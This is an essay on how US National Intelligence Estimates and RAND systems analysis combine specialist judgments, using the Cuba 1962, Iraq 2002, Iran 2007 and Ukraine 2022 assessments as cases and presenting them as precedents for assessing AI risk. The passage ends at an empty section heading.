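# National intelligence estimates and RAND systems analysis as precedents for assessing AI risk

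## Composite questions and the two professions built to answer them

A National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) is a formal, forward-looking judgment that the United States government issues on behalf of all its intelligence agencies. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed systems analysis for the US Air Force as a method of comparing future weapons, forces and policies. Both date from the first years of the Cold War, when officials in Washington kept facing questions that involved several fields and that no single field could answer.

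One such question, in the late 1950s, was how many intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) the Soviet Union would have in five years. Rocket engineers could answer part of it by judging from test flights whether Soviet designers had a missile that could reach the United States, and roughly when a factory could start mass-producing it. Photo interpreters could search aerial pictures for launch sites and count them. Economists could work out how many missiles Soviet industry could build if the leadership gave the program priority for metal, electronics and skilled labor. Specialists in Soviet politics had views on whether the leadership wanted to do that, which was a separate question because a state that can build 500 missiles may decide that 50 are enough.

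These findings can't simply be added together, because each one changes what the others mean. Suppose the photographs show no launch sites. If the engineers think the missile is still unreliable, that is to be expected, and the photographs are weak evidence about the size of the force in five years. If the engineers think the missile has been ready for a year, the same photographs suggest that the leadership has chosen to build few, or that the cameras have covered the wrong part of a very large country. No one specializes in choosing between those readings. Sherman Kent, the historian who ran the CIA's estimating office for most of this period, later tried and failed to commission an article on the episode for the agency's in-house journal. In *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates* (1994), a collection of his essays, he recalled that one reason, though not the main one, was that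 the analysts did not want to relive the days of "groping around in the uncertainties" of what the Soviets could build and how large a force they would want.

A composite question depends on evidence from several fields, none of which can settle it alone. Integrative judgment is the step from specialists' separate findings to one overall answer. In *An Appreciation of Systems Analysis*, the RAND economist Charles Hitch (1955) explained why that step is awkward. He wrote that people trust an expert's intuition within the expert's own field, but a choice among future bomber forces depends on several branches of technology, the operations and logistics of both sides, economics, politics, and the relations among all of these. Nobody is an expert in more than one or two of these areas, let alone the whole.

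Hitch also used arithmetic to show how badly good specialist guesses can combine. Take ten uncertain factors (will overseas bases be available? will the enemy have interceptors that work at 60,000 feet?) and suppose that the best guess on each has a 60 percent chance of being right. The chance that all ten are right is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about one in 165, so a planner who adopted every best guess would be preparing for a future that is very unlikely to occur. This calculation treats the factors as independent, which real ones seldom are. If they are correlated, the chance could be a good deal higher, but again no particular specialist has the job of working out which ones are.

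### The Office of National Estimates

American intelligence took up the problem because of Pearl Harbor. After the war, many people believed that a single authority with access to all the information then scattered among different offices could have foreseen the Japanese attack of December 1941. Donald Steury, the CIA historian who edited and introduced Kent's essays, describes the CIA, founded in 1947, as a response to that belief. A "departmental" organization such as the Office of Naval Intelligence studied reports on its own field, while the CIA was to be "national", with access to everything. Such access makes all-source analysis possible, which combines every kind of source, such as agents, intercepted messages, public material and, in later years, satellite images.

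The agency's first three years went badly. The intelligence units of the State Department and the armed services saw it as a rival and obstructed it. Its analysts reported that Soviet military power was limited, which angered the defense establishment because much of the argument for a large peacetime force depended on that power. An outside review in 1948 and 1949 was damning, and then the analysts failed to foresee the North Korean invasion of South Korea in June 1950. President Truman brought in General Walter Bedell Smith, Eisenhower's wartime chief of staff, to overhaul the agency. In November 1950 Smith set up the Office of National Estimates to produce a new kind of document, the NIE. William Langer, a Harvard diplomatic historian who had run the research branch of the wartime intelligence service, headed the office. His deputy, Kent, a Yale historian of nineteenth-century French elections,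 succeeded him in January 1952 and stayed until the end of 1967.

It was small, with a board of about a dozen senior people and a staff of about two dozen more. Of the thirteen board members in 1964–65, eight had academic experience and one had been a career military officer. Most were generalists. Other agencies supplied much of the specialist knowledge in written contributions, and the board's job was to combine it into an overall judgment.

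The specialists had a stake in the answer, which was a good reason to keep that job away from them. Kent gave the example of Army intelligence, which was willing to estimate that a large conventional war in Europe need not turn nuclear. The Army's doctrine and budget depended on this being true. An estimate that such wars would quickly go nuclear, and so become the Air Force's business, would come close to estimating "the US Army out of business". Kent did not think the officers were lying. They put the country first and the force needed to protect it second, and they could not bring themselves to question the need for that force. Rearranging the evidence could not correct this bias, so the job had to go to an institution with no force of its own to defend.

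*Beacon and Warning* (2018), an article on Kent and his office, says that Kent hoped for a science of prediction, in keeping with a postwar faith among scholars that human affairs follow laws much as physical systems do. Kent's own essay, *Words of Estimative Probability*, is more guarded. It separates things that are knowable but poorly known from things that nobody can know because the Soviets have not yet decided them. The range of a missile already on the test stand is knowable, but the size of the force in five years depends partly on a decision that no one in Moscow has made, which better spying will not uncover. Kent wrote that estimating "is what you do when you do not know", and an estimator still has to say something about the size of that future force.

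The office lasted until 1973, when William Colby, then director of central intelligence, replaced it with National Intelligence Officers, senior analysts who each covered a region or subject. Since 1979 these officers have formed the National Intelligence Council (NIC), which drafts and coordinates NIEs.

### Project RAND and systems analysis

RAND began as a way to keep civilian scientists working for the military after the Second World War. They had been extremely useful to the armed forces during the war, and General Henry "Hap" Arnold of the Army Air Forces did not want to lose them. RAND's *Our History* says the Army Air Forces created Project RAND in 1946, under contract with the Douglas Aircraft Company. Fisher and Walker, in *Operations Research and the RAND Corporation*, date the contract to December 1945 and the first report, on artificial satellites, to May 1946. In 1948 the project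 left Douglas and became an independent nonprofit corporation.

RAND's position was odder than that of Kent's office, because a single armed service paid for the work and had an obvious interest in the results. The terms of the arrangement protected the analysts' independence. According to RAND's own volume for the project's fiftieth anniversary in 1996, the mandate covered nearly everything that concerned the Air Force, with special weight on long-term issues. Analysts had ready access to decision-makers and, as far as possible, chose their own subjects. An anniversary volume is likely to favor its subject, but this one also records that unwelcome findings strained the relationship more than once. One such finding, from a study of where to base bombers, was that the Air Force should plan for surviving a Soviet first strike.

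RAND first hired mathematicians and engineers, then added economists and social scientists. For most of its history, its departments followed the academic disciplines. The Air Force also asked RAND to develop the study of the Soviet Union using every relevant discipline, though researchers had almost no means of observing the country directly. Those researchers included the anthropologist Margaret Mead and the economist Abram Bergson. The two professions were therefore never fully separate, but RAND's best-known product, systems analysis, was a different kind of work that grew out of wartime operations research.

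Operations research meant using scientific methods to get better results from equipment the forces already had. Hitch's example is the formation in which American B-17 bombers should fly to targets deep in Germany. The type and number of planes, the targets, the bombs and the German defenses were all fixed for the purposes of the problem. The aim was also fixed: to lose as few aircraft as possible for a given amount of destruction. Apart from the formation, perhaps only the flight path could vary, so an analyst had two, four or at most sixteen cases to compare.

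Choosing which bomber the Air Force should develop for ten years ahead is harder, because everything that was fixed can now vary. Hitch cut the problem down to ten variables, among them the speed, range and altitude of the aircraft, the number and location of the bases, the targets and the enemy's defenses. Even then, if each variable can take only two values, there are 2 to the tenth power, or 1,024, combinations to compare. If each can take four, there are more than a million. Computers help with the calculating, but somebody still has to find data for every case, so the analyst must throw out most of the variables before starting. Hitch admitted that analysts do this largely "by sheer judgment", and he thought that most systems analyses that go wrong go wrong at this point. Systems analysis therefore still requires integrative judgment, but the analyst exercises it at the start, when deciding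 what to include.

Edwin Paxson, who led a RAND study of strategic bombing, named this larger kind of inquiry systems analysis. It compares whole alternative systems by cost and effectiveness when both the objectives and the technology are uncertain. The cost of a bomber, for example, includes its bases, tankers, crews and repair depots. Quade and Boucher (1968), in *Systems Analysis and Policy Planning*, illustrate the uncertainty about objectives with a household. A man who has decided to buy a washing machine can compare prices and capacities. If he has decided only to spend more on his family's standard of living, he must choose among a car, a piano and a trip to Europe, and the hard part is finding out what the family wants. They see the analyst as typically in the second position. They recommend mixed teams for the same reason, since an economist, an engineer, a lawyer and a soldier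 will each see a different problem in the same facts.

The clearest example of what this could achieve is a RAND study of air defense that Hitch described. Air Force doctrine gave certain interceptors enough armament for a 50 percent chance of destroying a bomber they had caught, and experienced officers were content because nothing in the last war had done as well. The RAND team looked at the cost of the whole system. Getting an interceptor into position to fire was so expensive that even lavish armament barely changed the total, and the defense would face only one or very few massive atomic raids, so it could not wear the attackers down over time. Carrying more weapons would raise the system's killing power by nearly half, while the extra weight would reduce the aircraft's performance by about 5 percent. The old doctrine was wrong even though each specialist judgment behind it was defensible.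 Hitch acknowledged that the insight did not strictly need a systems analysis and that some officers had probably reached it on their own, but the doctrine did not change until the study appeared.

### Estimating and comparing

An estimator judges what exists now and what is likely later, such as how many missiles the Soviet Union has and how many it will probably have. A systems analyst compares possible responses. Quade and Boucher describe the aim of systems analysis as recommending policy, or at least suggesting it, which puts the work nearer to engineering than to science. Kent wanted estimators to avoid recommending or suggesting policy. He argued that they should be relevant and credible but should not make influence their goal, because policymakers may have domestic reasons for their decisions that intelligence officers know nothing about.

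The two kinds of work still depend on each other. Anyone comparing bombers for 1960 needs a figure for Soviet air defenses that year, and that figure is an estimate. Net assessment, a later practice that compares competitors to diagnose their strengths and weaknesses, drew on both. Both are also limited by decisions that nobody has made yet. Hitch remarked that the enemy probably did not know how he himself would act in 1960, which puts the question in Kent's category of the unknowable. An estimator can only attach odds to such a decision, but a systems analyst can sometimes find an option that does tolerably well whichever way it goes, or work out what insurance against the bad case would cost.

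Forecasts are also easier to check than comparisons of weapon systems. A forecast of the Soviet missile force in five years can be checked after five years, if the agencies can count the missiles by then. A comparison of five bomber systems mostly can't be, because the Air Force buys one or two of them and nobody learns how the others would have performed, and because the war the analysts were designing them for never came.

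The central question in assessing AI risk has the same structure as the missile question. How likely advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe depends on what the systems will be able to do, which is a question for machine-learning researchers, and on whether safeguards will hold, which is partly a question for security specialists. It also depends on how quickly firms will hand over important work to the systems and how governments and rival companies will behave under pressure. Part of the answer is undecided in Kent's sense, because it depends on choices that companies and legislatures have yet to make. Many of the people with the best technical knowledge work for the companies whose products are being assessed, which is the same problem that Army intelligence posed. Officials need both an estimate of the danger and a comparison of possible responses.

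The old methods may fail on the new question even though it resembles the old ones. Hitch himself asked who would be competent to design the analysis and interpret its results if nobody is expert in the whole field. He replied that designing a systems analysis takes less expertise than guessing the right answer without one. He offered examples but no systematic test, and he conceded that on broad questions the case for analysis was "comparatively unproved". Using either profession's methods to assess AI depends on some version of the same claim, that an organized procedure can make up for the missing expert.

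## How a national intelligence estimate is produced

Many agencies work on an NIE, but it belongs to one person. *The Law and Custom of the National Intelligence Estimate* (Kent, 1976) calls this by far the most important rule of the system. Since 2005 that person has been the director of national intelligence. In Kent's day it was the director of central intelligence, who also ran the CIA. The agency chiefs could argue with him but couldn't outvote him, even with a clear majority, and he couldn't make them agree. A chief who still disagreed at the end could say so in a footnote.

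The steps have changed little since 1950. *Estimative Intelligence* (Ford 1993), a history by a former vice chairman of the NIC, describes much the same sequence as Kent, and so does the NIC's official account, printed with its 2007 estimate on Iran. Kent's office took six to eight weeks to produce an average estimate, and a large one on Soviet forces could take six to eight months. During the Suez crisis of November 1956, one of Kent's colleagues drafted an estimate in about half an hour, and the agency chiefs cleared it around midnight. In 2007 the NIC said that an estimate normally took several months or more.

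### The request and the terms of reference

Requests for estimates come from senior civilian and military officials, Congress, or the NIC itself. Under Eisenhower, requests came on a schedule because the National Security Council's staff planned its policy papers months ahead and wanted an estimate to go with each. Kent's office could produce about 50 full estimates a year, so its chairman spent much of the planning meetings turning down requests.

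The terms of reference then turn the request into questions. They set out the subject, scope and time frame, and assign parts of the question to different agencies. In the 1950s the political questions went to the State Department and those about ground forces to Army intelligence. Kent wanted the questions chosen for their importance to the requester, whether or not anyone could answer them. Many of the agencies' representatives came from research offices and thought estimating was idle speculation. Some fought the terms for an estimate on France's prospects in Indochina because the terms didn't call for studies of the ports, railroads and telecommunications.

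Requesters sometimes didn't know what they wanted, so a senior member of the office could take the draft terms back to them and ask. When the question was how other countries would react to an American move, policymakers had to specify the move, because intelligence officers were not supposed to invent policies. In July 1965 the director, Admiral Raborn, drew up a list of possible American actions himself. The agency chiefs objected, Secretary of State Dean Rusk rewrote parts of the list, and events made the estimate out of date before anyone finished it.

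Mistakes in the questions sent to the agencies are hard to correct later, because the agencies base their research on those questions. If a question is too narrow, the agencies can answer it correctly and still mislead the person who asked it.

### Contributions and the draft

In the 1950s each agency made a written contribution to the estimate. Kent remembered the State Department's papers as solid scholarship, often better than anything the CIA could have produced. Contributing also gave analysts a stake in the result, and they began to talk about "our estimate on Taiwan". But they grew tired of writing long papers and finding only fragments in the finished text. After reorganizations under Kennedy shrank the research staffs at State and in the armed services, Kent's office relied more on afternoon discussions and on the CIA's own analysts. He worried when the Defense Intelligence Agency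 took over much of the three services' work, because he had learned a good deal from their different readings of the same evidence.

Producing an estimate requires agencies to share their intelligence. Banco and Landay (2026) reported in *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* that sharing across the federal government had slowed and at times stopped during President Trump's second term.

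Today a National Intelligence Officer is responsible for the draft. The officer chooses the drafter, often a CIA analyst, chairs the meetings, and defends the result before the agency chiefs. By custom the text is short and its conclusions come first. Ford wrote of the "tyranny" of the draft text, meaning that whatever the National Intelligence Council brings to the meeting dominates the discussion, however well or badly it reads. The other agencies can change its sentences, but they start from someone else's choice of what to include and what to put first.

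Specialists can also write drafts that are hard for lay readers to understand. An interagency committee on atomic energy wrote the yearly estimate of the Soviet nuclear program in language that mainly scientists could follow. In 1953 the director, Allen Dulles, ruled that Kent's board should oversee the summary, which was probably the only part senior officials would have time to read. The committee's chairman refused. The next year the committee sent its draft so late that the board could only read it, and the board began overseeing the summary only when a new chairman took over.

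### Coordination and dissent

Agency representatives then meet to go through the draft line by line. In Kent's experience, the best of them arrived with a sheet for each paragraph or two, showing the words they wanted to cut and their replacements. The worst said that a paragraph made them uncomfortable but couldn't explain why.

Kent could not remember a dispute in which one side had evidence the other lacked. People disagreed about how reliable the evidence was and what it implied, and their service's interests often seemed to influence them. The Air Force would have dissented from an estimate that the Soviets might be considering a mobile ICBM, because its leaders had decided that a rail-mobile missile was impractical. Naval intelligence objected to any hint that North Vietnam was sending supplies south in small boats along the coast. The US Navy was blockading that coast and, by its own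 figures, nothing got through. But Kent also saw representatives arrive with far-fetched arguments and drop them once the other agencies had examined the evidence.

The usual danger at this stage is that the agencies agree on wording too vague to be useful. If one agency thinks an attack is likely and another thinks it is unlikely, both can sign a sentence that calls an attack possible, but the reader learns almost nothing from it. Kent thought that requiring a compromise acceptable to all on every controversial estimate would have produced "meaningless platitudes". If the director had forced his text on the agencies, they would have rebelled. The right to dissent avoided both outcomes, and the chairman's duty was to find the real disagreement, isolate it and make whoever held the dissenting view state it. Kent admitted that clear sentences still usually became less precise as the chairman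 accommodated people whose views were closer to the draft.

A dissenter could write almost anything, even the Lord's Prayer, according to one director, but could not always choose where it was printed. One dissenter wrote several hundred words against a passage on Soviet forces and wanted them all printed beside the conclusions, where a hurried reader would see them. The chairman made him use a short version there and refer readers to the full one in the body.

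Dissents have since become more visible. By Ford's time an agency could put its alternative wording in the body of the estimate. In 2007 the NIC said it was explaining the reasons for disagreements and displaying them prominently in the key judgments, the summary at the front. Visible dissents do not always change decisions, and those in the 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons did not stop Congress from authorizing war. Officers must also be willing to dissent, and Curlee (2026) argues in *What They Want to Hear* that firings and revoked security clearances are teaching American intelligence officers to stay silent to keep their jobs.

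### Approval and release

The agency chiefs approve the final text at a meeting that the director chairs. General Smith once told them he was willing to publish an estimate from which they all dissented, though he didn't want to. Dulles nearly had to do so in February 1956, when the other chiefs all judged that any American arms for Israel would provoke very strong and united Arab opposition. Dulles thought there was an even chance of avoiding the worst if the shipment was moderate and largely defensive. He could not dissent from the estimate because it was legally his own, and he didn't want to put everyone else's view in a footnote, so he gave the majority view in one paragraph and his own in the next.

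Few people saw the finished estimate. In the 1950s Kent's office printed a few hundred copies of an ordinary secret estimate, and Kennedy limited one especially sensitive paper on Soviet forces to a hundred. Drafters could assume that most of their readers already followed the subject. They can rely on that less now that Congress asks for estimates and the key judgments may leak or become public.

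For almost three years in the late 1950s, Kent's office also compared about a hundred of its estimates with what had happened since. It could do this for economic growth or the date a new weapon entered service. For less tangible matters it often had only a newer estimate to compare the old one with, and the agency chiefs let the exercise lapse.

### The nine tradecraft standards

Many of the rules Kent described were customs. After the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the failure of the 2002 Iraq estimate, Congress required evaluations of how well analysts did their work. As the National Intelligence University recounts, this led to the first version of Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203) in 2007. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) replaced it with ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), which has since had technical amendments. It covers all analytic products,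 including NIEs. Analysis must be objective, independent of politics, timely and based on all available sources, and it must meet nine tradecraft standards:

1. Describe the quality and credibility of the sources, data and methods. This includes how old the information is, whether a source might be biased, and whether an adversary might have planted it.
2. Explain the uncertainty. Analysts state how likely an event is, using words from a fixed scale. If they also rate their confidence in the basis for the judgment, they must do so in a separate sentence.
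3. Keep evidence, assumptions and judgments apart. If an argument depends on an assumption, analysts say so and explain what follows if it is wrong.
4. Assess plausible alternatives, particularly where uncertainty is large or an unlikely event would have serious effects.
5. Address what the customer needs to know and what the findings imply, including any opportunities for action.
6. Argue clearly and logically. The main message comes first, and analysts acknowledge significant evidence against it.
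7. Say whether the judgment has changed since the last published analysis, and why. Analysts must also tell customers about significant disagreements between agencies.
8. Make the most accurate judgment that the information allows, and don't avoid a hard one for fear of being wrong. The message that the customer receives should be the one the analyst meant to send.
9. Use charts, maps or other images where they make the analysis clearer.

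A reviewer can check most of these by reading the product on the day it appears, but usually has to wait for events to judge its accuracy. A carefully sourced and clearly argued estimate can still turn out to be wrong, or be right and badly misread.

### The 2007 estimate on Iran

A nuclear weapon needs a working design and enough plutonium or highly enriched uranium. For Iran, enriching the uranium was the slow part, and the same technology can make fuel for power stations. In August 2002 a dissident group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. In 2005 the US intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. Congress then required a new classified estimate by early 2007, with an unclassified summary as far as protecting sources allowed (Carnegie Endowment, 2007).

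According to Treverton's (2013) case study for the CIA, *The 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iran's Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities*, a nearly final draft in June 2007 reached essentially the same conclusions as the 2005 estimate. After significant new intelligence came in, the analysts re-examined the old evidence, checked whether Iran might have planted the new material, and added an annex on other ways to read it. The finished estimate had 140 pages and 1,500 source notes. On November 27 the agency chiefs approved it, decided to keep it classified, and put the biggest change at the top. The first key judgment began with the finding, held with high confidence, that "in fall 2003, Tehran halted its nuclear weapons program".

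A footnote defined "nuclear weapons program" as work on designing and building a weapon, together with covert uranium conversion and enrichment. The definition excluded the conversion and enrichment that Iran had declared as civil, even though the declared enrichment, which Iran had resumed in January 2006, was the main target of American policy and United Nations sanctions. The clause therefore meant only that Iran had stopped its weapon design and secret enrichment. Open enrichment could still bring Iran close to a bomb, but anyone who took the words in their ordinary sense could conclude that the danger had passed.

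In the second half of the same sentence, however, the agencies stated that Iran was at least keeping open the option of developing weapons. Later in the key judgments, they assessed that Iran had made significant progress in installing centrifuges and could probably produce enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon sometime between 2010 and 2015.

President Bush decided to release the key judgments anyway, partly because he expected them to leak, and they came out on December 3. Stephen Hadley, the national security advisor, opened his briefing with Iran's covert program, but reporters wanted to know why the government had been wrong for two years. Iran's president called the estimate a "great victory". Bush later wrote that momentum for new sanctions had faded among the Europeans, Russians and Chinese. The Heritage Foundation, in *The Iran National Intelligence Estimate*, objected that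 the estimate's sweeping conclusion rested partly on a definition in a footnote.

The finding itself held up. Senior intelligence officials repeated it through early 2012, and later information tended to confirm it. Treverton puts much of the blame on narrow framing, since policymakers wanted to know how worried to be about all of Iran's nuclear activities. He seems right about the opening sentence, but less so about the questions the analysts set out to answer, which covered Iran's intentions, the pressures on its leaders and its capabilities over ten years. The introductory note also said the estimate would fully consider enrichment that could serve both civil and military purposes. The narrowing came from how the drafters defined one term and from the decision to open with it. That decision was consistent with the first version of ICD 203, which already called for analysts to point out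 changed judgments.

Hadley called the affair a "Greek tragedy" that nobody could have avoided, because the drafters had not written for the public and he could not rewrite their text without being accused of manipulation. By December that was probably true. But Congress had asked for an unclassified summary from the start, and its members were bound to compare the new judgment with the one from 2005. The drafters could have prevented much of the confusion by stating at the top that enrichment was continuing and that it determined how soon a bomb could be built. Treverton points out that the key judgments never stated the second fact.

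### One agreed text or visible disagreement

The drafters printed the agencies' disagreements in the main text of the key judgments, unlike the definition. The Department of Energy and the NIC had only moderate confidence that the halt covered Iran's entire weapons program. The State Department's intelligence bureau thought Iran was unlikely to have enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon before 2013. The intelligence profession has never settled how much of this disagreement a reader should see.

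Kent believed that an agreed text was worth having even though coordination made it less sharp. He thought it was most needed by readers like the president, who have to take part in a decision with only a layman's knowledge of the country concerned. Such readers are poorly equipped to judge between two groups of specialists who have read the same evidence, and if they get two answers they can pick the one that suits their policy. When a service dissents for the sake of its budget, printing the dissent also makes a special interest look like a finding. Kent thought that coordination had improved many more estimates than it had damaged, but he was relying on memory and had run the process for most of its existence.

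The case for showing disagreement starts from his own observation that the agencies usually had the same evidence and differed in judgment. If so, a text that leaves out the disagreement makes the evidence look more conclusive than it is. The State Department's later date for Iran showed readers that the timetable depended partly on how seriously one took Iran's technical problems, which a single range of years would not have shown. An agency chief whose dissent appears in a footnote also has less reason to complain privately to the White House. ICD 203 now requires agencies to tell customers about significant differences, but it does not specify how long a dissent should be or where it should appear.

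Kent's arrangement was a main text under one person's authority with the dissents attached. A 1947 directive had required an agreed statement of any dissent, but later versions dropped the requirement, and dissenters wrote what they liked. Kent regretted this because he thought both sides should want the difference defined as exactly as possible. If the Air Force writes a footnote saying only that it expects more bombers, readers have to guess why. If both sides had to agree on the wording, they might have to name the piece of evidence they read differently, or admit that there wasn't one.

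## Merging sources: Cuba in 1962, Iraq in 2002 and Ukraine in 2022

When two agencies draw different conclusions from the same reports, they may disagree about how much evidence the reports contain. Three reports that a factory makes nerve gas provide only one reason to believe it if they all repeat what one informant said, but an agency might count them as three.

Odds make the difference easy to calculate. Even odds mean a probability of 50 percent, and odds of 3 to 1 mean 75 percent. A report favors a claim 3 to 1 if it is three times as likely to arrive when the claim is true as when it is false. An analyst who starts at even odds multiplies them by three for each independent report, so three reports give 3 × 3 × 3, or 27 to 1, which is 96 percent. If all three trace back to one informant, the odds stay at 3 to 1, because the second and third reports would have arrived whether the informant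 was right or wrong. An analyst who treats them as three sources would put the chance of being wrong at about one in 28, when it is really one in four.

Often nobody knows whether the sources are connected, and even a small chance that they are can greatly weaken the evidence. Suppose each report has a 60 percent chance of arriving if the claim is true and a 20 percent chance if it is false. If the claim is false, three independent sources would all report it 8 times in a thousand (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), while a single informant whose story reached the analyst by three routes would produce all three reports 200 times in a thousand. For an analyst who started from even odds, a 10 percent chance of a single informant lowers the odds that the claim is true from 27 to 1 to about 9 to 1.

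All-source analysis helps because different kinds of source go wrong for different reasons. An informant may invent a story to win asylum, while a photograph of a building doesn't show what is inside. Agreement between the two is therefore stronger evidence than agreement between two informants. Analysts lose this benefit if they believe only the informants whose stories match the photographs, or only the reports that match what they already thought.

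### Cuba, September 1962

In the summer of 1962 the Soviet Union sharply increased its arms shipments to Cuba. On September 19 the American intelligence agencies issued a special estimate, CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962). They concluded that Moscow valued Cuba mainly for political reasons and was arming it to deter the United States from overthrowing Fidel Castro. They conceded that medium- and intermediate-range missiles on the island would give the Soviets a considerable military advantage. But they thought a submarine base was more likely, and that either would be incompatible with Soviet practice and policy. They also thought an offensive base might provoke the American intervention that Moscow wanted to prevent. On October 14 a U-2 spy plane photographed missile sites in Cuba.

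Kent (1964), in *A Crucial Estimate Relived*, admitted that his office had reached the wrong conclusion but defended its reasoning. In the six months before the discovery, observers in Cuba had supplied more than a thousand pieces of information. The CIA's inspector general later found eight that could be related to offensive weapons. Kent thought that two or three of these should have made the analysts stop and reconsider, but none of those had arrived by September 19.

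Without direct evidence, the estimators relied on what they knew of Soviet behavior. Soviet leaders had been cautious in earlier Cold War crises, and the estimators assumed that these leaders knew how angry Americans were about a communist government in Cuba. They judged that putting missiles there would be reckless, and Kent wrote that "we could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake". He rejected the practice of always estimating the worst case, because readers would either stop listening or become frightened and adopt a bad policy. He even found some vindication in the outcome, because Washington had reacted much as the estimators expected and Moscow had misread the Americans.

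Kent was right that he had almost no evidence of missiles, but his indirect arguments rested on a shared assumption. Past Soviet caution counted against missiles only if Khrushchev saw them as an unusually large risk, and the threat of American intervention would deter him only if he expected it. Both arguments therefore assumed that he would judge the American reaction as Washington did. Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, finds no sign in Kent's account that anyone tested this assumption. The estimators were wrong about what Khrushchev would do, although they had his main motive right. According to Smith, he did fear an American invasion, but he calculated that operational missiles would keep Washington from acting.

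The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board was harder on the agencies in its February 1963 report, which appears in CIA's *The Aftermath*. The board blamed thin coverage of Cuba, how firmly analysts believed that Moscow would not take the risk, and a lack of imagination in reading the signs. It listed 35 signs but acknowledged that they were easier to pick out in hindsight. The drafters had warned in the body of the estimate that the possibility of missiles needed careful examination, even though deploying them would run counter to Soviet policy, but they left this warning out of the conclusions.

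The board also described a fault in how the CIA combined its sources. In May 1962 the director of central intelligence, John McCone, had told analysts to consult the photo interpreters about any report that a photograph could verify. Analysts took this to mean that they could publish only what the photo interpreters had confirmed. The CIA proposed a long U-2 mission on September 10, but official caution and bad weather prevented any successful flight until September 26. Because the CIA published agents' and refugees' reports only if photographs confirmed them, it was in effect relying on one kind of source instead of two, and that source produced nothing for more than two weeks. Kent pointed out that photographs had repeatedly proved ground observers wrong. That was a good reason to check their reports, but not to withhold reports that no photograph had yet been able to test.

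The CIA inspector general found the estimators "unprepared to believe" that the Soviets might install offensive weapons. McCone had no secret source, but he did believe it and had told senior officials so on August 10. He was abroad when the agencies approved the estimate. Steury's introduction to Kent's essays credits the discovery of the missiles to McCone, who took the possibility seriously enough to press for U-2 flights against his analysts' advice.

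### Iraq, October 2002

Forty years later the agencies made the opposite mistake and reported weapons that did not exist. Senators asked for an estimate in September 2002, and the agencies produced it in about three weeks. They judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. After the invasion of March 2003, American search teams found no stockpiles and no active nuclear program. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reported on the failure in 2004, and a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb did so in 2005.

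The claim that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile plants came almost entirely from an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball. German intelligence passed on about a hundred reports from him but would not let American intelligence officers interview him. Analysts also cited three other human sources. The Defense Intelligence Agency had warned in May 2002 that one of them was a fabricator, but it never withdrew his report, and analysts kept using it. The Silberman-Robb commission concluded that Curveball had made his story up.

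The commission found a less obvious dependence in the judgment about chemical weapons. Analysts believed that Iraq was moving chemical munitions, largely because satellites had photographed a type of tanker truck at suspected depots. They thought these movements were increasing in 2002, but part of the apparent increase came from satellites photographing the sites more often.

The nuclear judgment depended heavily on aluminum tubes. Iraq had tried to buy tens of thousands of high-strength tubes, and the CIA and most other agencies thought they were rotors for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. Experts at the Department of Energy, who knew more about centrifuges than anyone else in the government, thought the tubes were poorly suited to that use. The tubes matched the dimensions of those Iraq already used in artillery rockets. The department still accepted, on other evidence, that Iraq was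 restarting its nuclear program. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on both points, but it relied on Energy's experts for the tubes. The two agencies' dissents on the tubes therefore rested on one technical opinion, which was the best available and was correct.

The Senate committee criticized what it called layering, in which analysts built new judgments on old ones without accounting for the uncertainty in the old ones. If a conclusion depends on three steps and each is 80 percent likely given the steps before it, the chance that all three hold is 51 percent, but an analyst who treats the first two as settled will report 80 percent.

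Robert Jervis, a political scientist who had advised the CIA, reviewed these inquiries in *Reports, Politics, and Intelligence Failures* (2006). He agreed that the analysis was poor but doubted that good analysis would have found the truth. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and deceived United Nations inspectors in the 1990s. It then endured years of sanctions that it could apparently have ended by proving it had disarmed. The natural explanation was that it still had something to hide. Jervis argued that better analysis would have done more to lower the agencies' confidence than to change their conclusion.

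Suppose Iraq's record alone justified odds of 4 to 1, or 80 percent, that it had banned weapons. Three independent reports that each favor the claim 3 to 1 would raise the odds to 108 to 1, or more than 99 percent. If the reports turned out to be worthless, an analyst would return to 80 percent and still write that Iraq probably had the weapons.

Jervis's argument is convincing for chemical and biological weapons but weaker for the nuclear program. Inspectors had dismantled that program in the 1990s, the government's centrifuge experts doubted the main new evidence, and the State Department's intelligence bureau did reach a different conclusion. Lower confidence could also have changed how analysts read later evidence. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and had found no stockpiles by the time the war began. An analyst who was 80 percent sure that Iraq had stockpiles should have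 treated this as important evidence, while one who was almost certain could attribute it to Iraqi deception.

### Ukraine, February 2022

American intelligence did much better at foreseeing Russia's invasion of Ukraine. By early December 2021, US officials were telling reporters that Moscow was planning an offensive with as many as 175,000 troops. On February 18, 2022, President Biden said he was convinced that Vladimir Putin had decided to attack, and Russian forces crossed the border six days later. Satellite images showed the troops gathering, which could have been a bluff, but secret intelligence on Russian planning indicated that they were there to invade. That intelligence could have been a deception if taken alone, but a deception would have been harder to sustain with an army that size in the field.

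French intelligence had doubted that Russia would invade. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, told *Le Monde* in March 2022 that his services had expected the conquest of Ukraine to be monstrously costly and thought Russia had other options. They were right about the cost but, like Kent's office in 1962, went wrong by assuming that the other side's leader saw it too.

The Americans made the reverse error. They foresaw Russia's decision to invade but expected Kyiv to fall within days. At a hearing in May 2022, Senator Angus King reminded intelligence chiefs that they had predicted the city would fall in three or four days and the war would last about two weeks. Ukrainian forces held Kyiv, and by early April the Russians had withdrawn from the area around it. Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, had told Congress in March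 that he had questioned the Ukrainians' will to fight and that this was a bad assessment.

Forecasting whether Russia would invade required different evidence from forecasting how the fighting would go. Putin's plan existed before the invasion, so spies and intercepts could reveal it. The result of the fighting depended on how well Russian units could supply themselves and how hard Ukrainians would resist, which nobody could learn from a Russian document. Good access to Russian planning may even have misled analysts, because a plan that assumes a quick victory is evidence of what the planners believe but weak evidence of how the other side will fight.

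### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

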